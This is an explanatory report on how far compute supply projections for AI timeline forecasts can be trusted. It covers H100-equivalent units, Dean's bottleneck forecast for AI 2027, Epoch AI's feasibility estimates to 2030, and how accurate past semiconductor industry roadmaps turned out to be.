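# How trustworthy are the compute supply projections behind AI timeline forecasts?

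## What is a compute supply projection?

A compute supply projection is an estimate of how much computing power will exist for artificial intelligence, or be available to one developer, in future years. "Compute" means the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Epoch AI, a research group that gathers much of the public data on the subject, reports in its overview *AI scaling* that developers who used more compute, electricity and data have consistently got better systems. Many AI timeline forecasts, which estimate when AI will reach a stated level of capability, usually as a probability distribution, therefore rely on a compute projection. Errors in the projection carry over into the forecast.

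Researchers measure an amount of computing in floating-point operations (FLOP) and the speed of a chip or data centre in operations per second (FLOP/s). Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. The largest training run on public record in mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. The H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the hardware supplement to the scenario AI 2027, assumes that chips run at 40% of that speed during training. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would need nearly five months for a run of Grok 4's size.

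Chips differ in power, so forecasters convert a stock of chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same total processing performance. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, bases the conversion on each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Dean multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, which usually gives a similar ratio. Both measures come from specification sheets and leave out how fast a chip's memory delivers data, which also affects how fast the chip runs a trained model. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A projection in H100e can therefore understate how much work the chips can do, even if it counts them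 correctly.

The compute stock is all the AI chips installed at a given date, and yearly production is what factories add to it in a year. The two are easy to confuse in AI because the stock grows so fast that they are similar in size. In Dean's projection, factories make 60 million H100e in 2027, and the stock reaches 100 million by the end of that year. Old chips hardly matter to the total because Epoch AI estimates that they last perhaps three to six years, and by then newer, faster chips provide far more of the compute.

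### From wafer to developer

An AI chip begins as a silicon wafer. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds them data. TSMC then joins logic and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the logic is made about 16 weeks before a chip ships and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. Finished chips must then be installed in servers, in a data centre with cooling and a power supply, before anyone can use them.

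The main bottleneck in this chain changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the main shortage was in packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then in memory later in 2025. Further down the chain, the delay comes from getting electricity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model to compare data centre sites in different countries and concludes that how quickly a site can start running matters more than energy prices or tax breaks.

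The last step is to estimate who uses the chips. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e at that date, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million, and reports that about half of the company's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to serving users. Working out the compute available for a training run from world supply therefore takes two more estimates, the developer's share of the world's chips and the part of that share used for training. World supply is far larger than what a single training run uses. A fair guess is that 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. At 40% of full speed, they would perform about 400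 times as many operations in a year as went into training Grok 4.

### The calculation inside a timeline

Compute-based timelines have a simple core. The forecaster names a requirement, the training compute that a model of the stated capability would need, and divides it by what a developer can muster now. The result is a gap, and the question becomes how many years of growth will close it. Physical compute grows. So does the value of each operation, because of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Multiplying the two gives effective compute. In symbols:

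years = ln(R / A) ÷ ln(g × a)

Here R is the requirement, A the training compute available today, g the yearly growth factor of physical compute, and a the yearly gain from algorithms. Suppose R is a thousand times A, and each year physical compute triples and better algorithms double the value of each operation. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year and reaches R in 3.9 years.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, known as Biological Anchors, has this structure. *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) explains that Cotra calculated the supply side by multiplying three factors, which are the price of an operation, spending on one training run, and algorithmic progress. She let each factor grow exponentially and then level off, so the constant growth in the formula above is a simplification that suits the early years. Her supply side gives the number of operations a developer could pay for.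 A projection of physical supply addresses whether factories and power companies could deliver the chips and electricity, which her estimate leaves open.

The growth factor g describes a single developer's compute, which can grow faster than the world's supply for a while. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. That is faster than the supply of chips has grown, partly because the leading developers have been taking a larger share of the world's compute. This source of growth runs out as their share approaches 100%. In 2025, OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute while the world's stock tripled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

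### Four things that people call forecasts

Some projections, called trend extrapolations, assume that a past growth rate will continue. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) does this for the largest AI installations and projects a system that draws 9 gigawatts (GW), roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. An extrapolation is wrong when the growth rate changes, and the method can't predict such a change because it doesn't include the causes of the trend. The growth rate may also come from a short period. For example, Epoch AI's finding that the record for the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024 rests on about two years of data.

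In a bottleneck model, the author estimates the supply of each input separately, and the scarcest one sets the total. Dean treats wafers, packaging and memory this way. Readers can see what limits supply and dispute each estimate separately. The model can fail if the author misjudges the supply of an input or omits the one that turns out to be scarce. For example, an analyst who watched only packaging in 2024 would have missed the memory shortage of 2025.

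A scenario shows what would follow from stated assumptions, which its author need not believe. Epoch AI offers a "naïve illustration" in which the two largest AI developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their holdings each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. A real share of 35% in five years would not be a forecasting error, though critics could still dispute the arithmetic or question why these assumptions deserved attention. Dean separates forecast from scenario within a single document, describing the sections on production and distribution as an informed forecast and those on how a company uses its chips as heavily dependent on the fast progress that AI 2027 describes. Quoting a number from those later sections as a plain forecast changes its meaning by leaving out that assumption.

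Plans and targets describe what a company intends to do. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 GW of data centre capacity and expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A company that misses a target may have failed to build what it planned, or it may have changed its mind, which is not a failure of execution. Targets also affect the outcome, because suppliers who believe them expand. For this reason, the chip industry's roadmaps, which are shared schedules of technical targets, are partly forecasts and partly plans. Their track record reflects how well the industry carried out its plans as well as how well it predicted the future.

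Few documents are pure specimens. Dean's bottleneck model, for instance, includes an extrapolated trend in chip efficiency and the expansion plans of chip suppliers.

### Wrong level, wrong rate, wrong date

The stock at the end of 2025 shows how a projection can go wrong. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, but buyers need time to install them. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were operating if the lag is one quarter and 12 million if it is two. A forecaster who starts from 16 million and projects growth of 2.25x a year, the rate in Dean's forecast, would get 182 million H100e at the end of 2028. The table compares this projection with three ways the world might differ from it.

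| What happens | Stock at end of 2025 | Yearly growth | Stock at end of 2028 | Error of the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As projected | 16 million | 2.25x | 182 million | none |
| The starting level was lower | 12 million | 2.25x | 137 million | 1.3x too high |
| Growth is faster | 16 million | 3x | 432 million | 2.4x too low |
| Growth begins a year late | 16 million | none in 2026, then 2.25x | 81 million | 2.25x too high |

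An error in the starting level stays proportional, so a forecast that is a third too high in 2025 is still a third too high in 2028. If supply grows 2.25x a year, that error equals about four months of growth. An error in the growth rate compounds. Tripling every year gives 27x after three years, while growing 2.25x a year gives 11x, and the ratio between the two rises by a third with each further year. A one-year delay divides the projected supply by one year's growth factor, so it lowers the projection by a larger proportion when the industry is growing faster.

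On a smooth curve, a late start looks the same as a low starting level, and a single measurement can't distinguish them. The difference is clearer for single large projects. If a gigawatt campus opens in 2028 instead of 2027, the shortfall lasts a year, whereas a shortfall from chips that never existed persists.

Growth rates deserve the most suspicion over horizons of several years, because measurements of them differ so much. Epoch AI estimated that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. In October 2026, it found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. An older Epoch AI series, for Nvidia's chips alone, gives 2.3x a year since 2019. All three can be correct, since they cover different chips and periods, and the 2.5x measures quarterly additions while the others measure a running total. But extending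 them for three years would multiply today's figure by about 36, 16 or 12. Estimates of the starting level are more certain, with most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales database reaching about 1.5x in either direction.

### Are chip roadmaps and energy outlooks fair comparisons?

Detailed estimates of the world's AI chips go back only to about 2022, too short a time to show how projections of them usually fail. The chip industry's roadmaps and the energy agencies' outlooks can be checked against decades of results. They also forecast physical equipment that, like AI chips, is expensive, takes a long time to build and gets cheaper as the industry learns.

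In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. He expects projects totaling 183 GW to be completed in the United States by 2032. Together with work on later projects, they would cost about 3.6% of US GDP each year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms took. Compute supply on this scale depends on lenders and expected demand, as the supply of power plants does.

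Lead times matter too, because much of next year's supply follows from orders and construction already under way, while supply five years out depends on decisions nobody has made yet. Delays are common and expensive. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that losing one year costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its value. Forecasters must also account for unit costs. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a forecaster can predict spending correctly and still get the number of H100e wrong, as energy forecasters can with solar panels.

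The comparison is weaker on speed. Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, implies growth of 1.4x a year. A roadmap that runs two years late is therefore off by a factor of two. If AI compute grows 2.5x a year, the same delay produces an error of about a factor of six. The historical record can show which way forecasters tend to err and by how many years, but past percentage errors do not apply to AI compute.

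AI compute also has few buyers and few suppliers. Five companies own 71% of the stock, one manufacturer makes nearly all the advanced logic, and three make the memory, so one board's decision or one factory's trouble can move the world total. When thousands of firms and households decide separately, many of their surprises cancel out. The existing stock of chips is also a weak guide to the future stock. Power plants run for decades, so even a bad energy outlook gets most of its projected capacity from plants that already exist, whereas in Dean's projection the final year's chips make up 60% of the stock.

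The difference in speed may shrink. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. Once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, that spending would have to more than double each year to keep their compute growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, AI compute will have to grow more like the older industries, and their record will be a better guide to it than it is now.

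## How are current compute projections built?

Dean published his forecast in April 2025 for AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI comes to automate AI research during 2027. He estimates how fast factories can produce AI chips, what share of the stock the leading company will use, and how much of that share will go into training. To estimate supply, he multiplies two growth rates. Chip efficiency (performance per unit of silicon area) rises 1.35x a year, and the total area of AI chips that factories produce rises 1.65x a year. The product is 2.23x, which Dean rounds to 2.25x. At that rate, the stock grows from about 10 million H100e in March 2025 to the 100 million he projects for the end of 2027.

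### Better chips and more of them

The 1.35x annual gain is a historical trend from Epoch AI's data, and Dean compares it with Nvidia's product plans. The H100's successor, the B200, is 2.5 times as fast at 16-bit precision. Dean expected the next generation, the R200, to be six times as fast as the H100 and in wide use within three years. The R200 would also have about 2.4 times as much silicon as the H100, so the gain per unit of area would be 2.5x, the same as 1.35x a year over three years. This check is limited because Nvidia had not yet released the R200, and Dean estimated its speed from expected changes in chip size and manufacturing process.

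Performance per dollar also grows unevenly, so a forecast with the right average rate can still be far off in any one year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), performance per dollar has risen 1.49x a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024. It then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, came to make up most new spending.

Dean projects chip production by looking for the input that will run short. He doesn't expect logic wafers to be that input before 2028. By his estimate, TSMC's two most advanced families of production lines could have made about 70 million H100-sized chips in 2023, and AI chips used at most 3% of that capacity. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of the capacity by 2027. After that, he expects wafers to slow production growth to around 1.25x a year.

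Packaging and high-bandwidth memory are scarcer. Both reportedly expanded 2.5x from 2023 to 2024, but TSMC announced that it would increase packaging capacity 1.6x a year through 2026, and SK Hynix projected a 1.6x increase in demand for its memory. Dean thought that both would beat these figures and expand 2x a year. He then divided by 1.2 because both were getting harder to make, as packaging moved towards three-dimensional designs and memory stacks went from 8 layers to 12 and 16. The result is 1.67x, which he rounds to 1.65x.

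His table gives this row for yearly production:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced (H100e) | 2 million | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |

The 60 million for 2027 is 25 million H100-sized chips multiplied by an efficiency 2.4 times that of the H100. The inputs behind it differ in how much evidence supports them:

| Input | Value | Basis |
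|---|---|---|
| Production in 2023 | 2 million H100e | Data, partly estimated |
| Growth of chip efficiency | 1.35x a year | Data, extrapolated |
| Expansion of packaging and memory, 2023 to 2024 | 2.5x | Data, from reports |
| Planned expansion of packaging | 1.6x a year | Supplier guidance |
| Projected demand for memory | 1.6x | Supplier guidance |
| Expansion of both before the penalty | 2x a year | Judgement |
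| Penalty for difficulty | 1.2x a year | Judgement |
| Efficiency in 2027 | 2.4 times the H100 instead of 2.2 | Judgement |

The optimistic and pessimistic judgements almost cancel out, leaving a rate of 1.65x, close to the 1.6x the suppliers had announced. At 1.65x, the calculation gives a stock of 90 million H100e in December 2027. (Rounding and the extra efficiency in 2027 account for the rest of Dean's 100 million.) It would give 83 million at the suppliers' rate, and 154 million without the penalty. The forecast is therefore no more reliable than the suppliers' guidance, unless the two judgements happen to adjust it in the right direction.

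The last row of the table makes the production forecast depend slightly on the AI 2027 scenario's assumptions about AI progress. The trend alone gives an efficiency of 2.2 times the H100, but Dean raised it to 2.4, mainly because he expected a wave of chips specialised for running models, some of which AI would help to design. This adds about 5 million H100e, which is a small change.

Another weakness of bottleneck models is that they tend to overestimate chip supply when two inputs are equally scarce and the forecaster enters the best guess for each. Suppose packaging and memory each have an even chance of growing at least 1.65x a year. A chip needs both, and if the two vary independently, the chance that both grow that fast is only one in four. In reality they respond to the same demand, so the chance is higher, but still below even.

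Dean calculates electricity use and spending last, by multiplying the number of chips by the power and cost of each, so neither limits the total in this model. For 2027 he gets 62 GW of AI data centres worldwide and $1 trillion in yearly spending. About 50 GW would be in the United States, roughly 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. He gives that percentage for scale and doesn't model whether grid connections and new power plants would be ready in time.

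### From the world's chips to one training run

Dean projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4x a year, faster than the world's stock, because its share of the world's chips will rise 1.5x a year. He uses OpenAI as the example. He infers from a press report of its computing costs that it rented an average of 250,000 H100s in 2024 and about 460,000 by the end of the year, or 5% of the world's stock. He projects that the leading company's share will reach 15% to 20% by the end of 2027.

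Little of that rise is based on supply-chain evidence. Dean expects the leading company's revenue to grow from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027, which lets it outbid others. Dean also projects that the share of the world's compute used by the rest of the United States will fall from 23% to 11%, and the share used by the rest of the world outside China from 18% to 11%. The company also spends about $90 billion on building its own data centres, which give it about 6% of the world's compute. Dean calls the single leader a relatively uncertain part of the projection and says that readers can take it to mean the top one to three companies.

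One of the training runs in his forecast shows how the estimates combine. The model that AI 2027 calls Agent-2 trains from April 2026 to March 2027, when the world has an average of 38 million H100e. The company uses 14% of them and devotes 36% of its share to training:

38 million × 14% × 36% ≈ 1.9 million H100e

Running for a year at 30% to 40% of full speed, these chips perform about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 40 times the training compute of Grok 4. If the company had 10% of the world's chips instead of 14%, and used 30% of its chips for training instead of 36%, the training run would be 40% smaller even if chip production stayed the same. For a timeline that depends on training compute, these two shares matter as much as the packaging and memory estimates, and there is less evidence for them.

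### What is feasible by 2030

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in August 2024, examines whether it is technically possible for training compute to keep growing about 4x a year until the end of the decade. That pace is faster than the growth of mobile phone adoption in the 1980s (2x a year) or solar installation in the 2000s (1.5x). The paper estimates the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow, assuming that a run lasts two to nine months and that one developer can gather 10% to 40% of the available chips or distributed power.

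| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | no separate supply figure | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Tokens are the pieces of text, images or sound that a model learns from. The web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and the researchers thought images, video and audio might triple the usable amount. The latency limit arises because a model takes time to process each batch of data and update itself, and larger models need more steps in sequence. Developers can put more data into each batch, but beyond a certain size the extra data adds little, so a training run of fixed length has a maximum size however many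 chips it uses.

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be possible by 2030, as far beyond GPT-4 in compute as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. Power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. The 2 × 10²⁹ figure is a central estimate, and the low ends of the ranges for power, chips and data all fall below it, in the case of power by a factor of ten or more.

The power calculation shows where that uncertainty comes from. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 MW including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of 4, 8-bit arithmetic by a factor of 2, and longer training by a factor of 3. Together these cut it by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 GW. If training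 took 72 days, as Llama's did, the run would need about 17 GW.

On the supply side, US data centres had around 40 GW of capacity. At 15% growth a year, they would have 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the most AI capacity might hold a third of that and use 80% of its share for one training run, or 8 GW. Because the AI figure is total capacity minus other uses, it is sensitive to small changes in the total. With 20% growth, about 55 GW would be left for AI, and with 10% only about 10 GW. Both rates lie within the range of 10% to 30% that Epoch AI considered achievable.

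In the AI 2027 forecast, published eight months later, Dean expects about 50 GW of AI data centres in the United States by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's central case is only 30 GW three years after that, even though Epoch AI was estimating what could be built. Its researchers based their estimate of feasible growth on what utilities and analysts expected to happen, which they noted made it arguably conservative. Dean started from the supply of chips and derived the power demand from it.

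A feasible run is one that developers could carry out if they chose to, while an expected run is one that a forecaster thinks they will carry out. Whether they will depends mostly on money. Epoch AI stated that runs of this size would depend on companies' willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, but its report did not fully analyze that decision. For example, if a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP has a 70% chance of being possible by 2030, and a 60% chance of being funded if it is possible, the chance that it happens is 42%. A timeline model that uses the feasible figure as its median leaves out the probability of funding.

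Epoch AI's 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, moved closer to a forecast by extrapolating existing trends. It concluded that scaling could probably continue to 2030, and that the largest models would then require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and gigawatts of power. The same year, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the US electricity industry, estimated that the largest training run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. The earlier analysis's figures of 6 GW and 8 GW are both in the lower half of that range. If chip efficiency and the length of the run stay the same, training compute also varies roughly fourfold across the range.

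### Slower growth in the newer projections

Later work has dropped the constant growth rate. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its original timeline forecast with the AI Futures Model, which takes compute for training and compute for experiments as separate inputs. The clearest published account of slowing growth is the compute forecast for *Europe 2031* (2026), a scenario about Europe's position in AI. It draws on the AI Futures Project's earlier forecast and forthcoming work. In this projection, the yearly growth of AI compute falls from 3.4x historically to about 2.2x now and 1.25x by 2031. World capacity rises from about 30 GW at the start of 2026, already twice the figure in Dean's table for 2025, to about 370 GW in 2031.

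Without the slowdown, growth of 2.2x a year would turn 30 GW into more than 1,500 GW in five years, which exceeds the installed capacity of all US power plants. *Europe 2031* also attributes an estimate of 435 GW by 2030 to the AI Futures Project's 2025 work, so the new path reaches a somewhat lower level a year later.

The slowdown comes from a bottleneck further up the supply chain. Manufacturers print the finest patterns on advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Building on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel, the forecast assumes that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031, enough in theory to produce 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. If half of their capacity went to AI chips, they would produce 390 to 430 GW, more than the projected 370 GW. At 40%, they would produce 312 to 348 GW, which might not be enough, since the projection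 requires about 340 GW on top of existing capacity.

Dean had expected something similar because he thought wafer production would become the limit after 2027. The new forecast represents this limit as a declining growth rate. Recent data support only part of the decline. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report signs that growth in new capacity has kept slowing since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The fall to 1.25x therefore depends on the argument about EUV machines, which might be right but nobody can yet check against chip sales.

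Growth can also be unusually fast in a single quarter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, doubled the compute it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026. It shipped about 65% more chips, and they were more powerful on average. At Dean's rate, production would take a year to grow that much.

### What H100-equivalents leave out

H100e and gigawatts don't measure how fast a chip can read from its memory. That speed often limits how fast the chip can run a trained model, because for each new token the chip has to read the model's parameters and stored data about the text so far.

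Dean recognised the problem and switched units when he estimated how many AI researchers a company could run in 2027. He imagined a chip with 100 times the arithmetic speed of an H100 and 200 times its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes at 4-bit precision. If the chip serves 440 copies at once, their stored context takes up another 11 terabytes, so the chip must read 16 terabytes to produce one token for each copy. At 720 terabytes per second, it can do this 45 times a second. Arithmetic speed does not enter the calculation, so counting the chip as 100 H100e would have missed half of its advantage.

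Bandwidth alone doesn't work as a replacement. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* reports that the total bandwidth of high-bandwidth memory shipped in AI chips has grown 4.1x a year, but notes that this series misses chips with memory built into the processor. One such chip, Groq's LPU, has no high-bandwidth memory and moves data at 150 terabytes per second, many times faster than a B200. This design limits how much memory a chip can hold. Cerebras's WSE-3, which also keeps its memory on the chip, has about 5,800 times the bandwidth of an H100 by Dean's figures but holds only 44 gigabytes, about half as much as the H100.

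*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by arithmetic speed. By this index, agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If the ratio between the two, about 1.8, persisted for three years, a projection in H100e would understate the growth of agent capacity by a factor of 5.5. One year of data is not enough to expect that, since a new generation of chips may improve memory and communication in one jump.

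Another approach is to measure output. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the world's capacity to run models and finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Output is closer to what users care about, but the number of tokens a chip can produce depends on the model it runs, so the measure reflects software as well as hardware.

How much the choice of unit affects a timeline depends on how the compute is used. H100e are a good measure of compute for pretraining, the first and most arithmetic-heavy stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. In Dean's projection, pretraining falls from 24% of the leading company's compute in 2024 to 1% at the end of 2027. A growing share goes to generating training data, running experiments and training models through trial and error, much of which requires models to produce text.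 If he is right, H100e will become a poorer measure of useful compute over the years his forecast covers.

Measuring compute in gigawatts can also mislead, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. *Europe 2031* puts China's share of the world's AI compute at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, which implies that Chinese data centres use around 2.5 times as much power per H100e as those elsewhere. Growth rates need converting too. Dean assumes that chips become 1.26x more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, new capacity that grew 1.25x a year in gigawatts would grow nearly 1.6x a year in H100e.

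## How accurate were the chip industry's own roadmaps?

Dean's production forecast relies on what chip suppliers say about their own plans. From 1992 to 2015, the chip industry jointly published such plans as roadmaps covering the next 15 years, and most of the dates in them have now passed. The roadmaps of the 1990s underestimated how fast chip makers would shrink the features on a chip. The 2001 edition overestimated how fast processors would run, and its projection for 2010 was three times the actual speed.

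### How the industry wrote its schedule

Chip industry roadmapping began in the United States. Spencer and Seidel (2004), who both worked at SEMATECH, describe it in *International Technology Roadmaps*. SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, held its first planning workshops in 1987. In 1991 a federal advisory committee gathered nearly 100 specialists to ask whether American companies could make chips with features of 0.12 micrometres by 2000, about one generation ahead of existing forecasts. Most of the industry thought this plan, called MicroTech 2000, was technically possible but doubted that the faster pace would be profitable.

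The Semiconductor Industry Association then took over the work. In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas under Gordon Moore, Intel's chairman, and set out what the next five generations of chips would need, up to 2007. New editions followed in 1994 and 1997. In 1998 the industry associations of Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). 839 volunteers worked on the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001), more than half of them from chip makers.

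A coordinating committee first drafted a table of headline targets. Working groups on lithography (printing patterns on the wafer), wiring, packaging and other fields then worked out what their own field had to deliver. The headline targets came partly from the industry's desire to keep cutting the cost of a transistor or a bit of memory by 25 to 30% a year. The 2001 edition says this top-down pressure was meant to offset the working groups' tendency to be cautious.

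The committee also coloured the targets by confidence. Red marked targets with no known solution that factories could use, and the committee warned readers not to treat these as commitments. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition* (2011) describes itself as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide for research, whose targets could still reasonably inform forecasts where a solution was known. It is fair to judge the accuracy of the target dates because chip makers and their suppliers planned around them anyway.

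### The record, edition by edition

The best measure of shrinking is half-pitch, which is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines in the densest part of a chip. For most of this period, memory chips (DRAM) had the smallest half-pitch, and the "feature size" in early roadmaps corresponds to this measurement. The outcomes below for half-pitch, gate length and clock speed are mostly figures in later editions for the year of that edition. Half-pitch fell from 130 nanometres (nm) in 2001 to 36 nm in 2011, so it would have reached 100 nm in 2003 if it fell at a constant rate. A projection was "too slow" if the industry reached the target before the projected date.

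| Edition | Target | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 (MicroTech 2000) | 0.12 micrometres by 2000 | 0.13 in 2001 | About 1 year too fast |
| 1992 | 0.10 micrometres in 2007 | About 2003 | 4 years too slow |
| 1994 | 0.13 micrometres in 2004 | 2001 | 3 years too slow |
| 1994 | 300 mm wafers for the generation due in 2001 | 2001 | On time |
| 1999 | Half-pitch of 100 nm in 2005 | About 2003 | 2 years too slow |
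| 2001 | Half-pitch of 32 nm in 2013 | About 2012 | 1 year too slow |
| 2001 | Printed gate length of 35 nm in 2007 | 2011 | 4 years too fast |
| 2001 | Clock frequency of 11.5 GHz in 2010 | 3.6 GHz | 3.2x too high |
| 2001 | 450 mm wafers in 2013 | Not in production by 2026 | Abandoned |
| 2010 | Clock frequency of 5.9 GHz in 2010 | 3.6 GHz | 1.6x too high |
| 2010 | Multi-gate transistors in 2015 | 2011 | 4 years too slow |
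| 2011 | EUV lithography for processors in 2015 | 2018 to 2019 | 3 to 4 years too fast |

The dates are not perfectly comparable because the ITRS changed its definition of production. In 2001, a technology counted as in production once two companies were making 10,000 parts a month. In 2011, one company was enough, and a second usually followed within months. This change matters little for errors of three or four years, but it could explain part of the one-year error in the 2001 edition's half-pitch target.

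### Shrinking went faster than planned

The 1994 roadmap assumed that Moore's law, which it took to mean a fourfold increase in complexity every three years, would hold for another 15 years. Spencer and Seidel reported in 1995 that many experts thought this too optimistic, but that the roadmap committee kept the assumption because nobody could agree on when or how progress would slow.

The experts had worried that the 1994 roadmap was too fast, but it was too slow. It allowed three years for each generation of chips, with features 0.7 times the size of the last, and the industry took two. The roadmap therefore fell another year behind with every generation. Makers reached 0.25 micrometres in 1997 instead of 1998, 0.18 in 1999 instead of 2001, and 0.13 in 2001 instead of 2004. The deliberately ambitious MicroTech 2000 plan, which the industry had suspected of being uneconomic, was more accurate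 than either of the consensus roadmaps that followed it.

By 2000 the industry had been outpacing the committee's forecasts for a decade, and the committee tried to catch up. *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, that year's update of the headline tables, presents three scenarios for half-pitch and bases its numbers on the most aggressive. Even this scenario had the industry returning to one generation every three years after 2001. The 2001 edition kept that path, which gives a half-pitch of about 40 nm in 2011. The actual figure was 36 nm, so the forecast was off by only about a year over ten years. The predicted slowdown did begin around 2001, and the industry averaged one generation every 2.8 years from then to 2011.

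The warnings of an approaching barrier were less useful. The 1999 edition described a "Red Brick Wall" at the 100 nm generation, due in 2005, where the industry lacked solutions to a wide range of problems. Two years later the ITRS said the industry could hit the wall as early as 2003. Chip makers reached 100 nm at about that time and kept going. The industry normally had no known solutions for targets a few years away, so the lack of them was weak evidence that progress would stop.

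### Clock speed and gate length went slower

Clock frequency is the number of cycles a processor completes per second. Roadmap editions up to 2000 modelled it as doubling with every generation. The 2001 edition started from 1.7 GHz and projected 6.7 GHz in 2007, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016.

The same edition's figures for voltage and power show what this depended on. The power that a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to

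switched capacitance × voltage² × frequency

The roadmap called for frequency to rise 17-fold from 2001 to 2016 while the supply voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.4 volts. If the switched capacitance stays the same, these changes raise power by a factor of about 2.3. The roadmap allowed a high-performance chip to go from 130 to 288 watts, a factor of 2.2, so the plan was consistent. But it depended on the low voltage, because at 0.9 volts the same chip would have drawn about 1,500 watts. Designers could not keep cutting the voltage, because transistors that switch at low voltages also leak current when they are off, and the leakage grows exponentially as the switching threshold falls.

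The ITRS took a decade to fully reflect this in its projections. Its 2005 edition still projected that clock frequency would grow 18% a year. The 2007 edition cut this to 8%, and the 2011 edition cut it to 4%. The starting level was also too high. A comparison the ITRS printed in 2011 shows that its previous projection had put the 2009 clock frequency at 5.5 GHz, about 1.6 times the revised figure of 3.5 GHz. The final correction has held up well so far. It gave 6.2 GHz for 2024, the year Intel released a desktop processor with a peak of 6.2 GHz.

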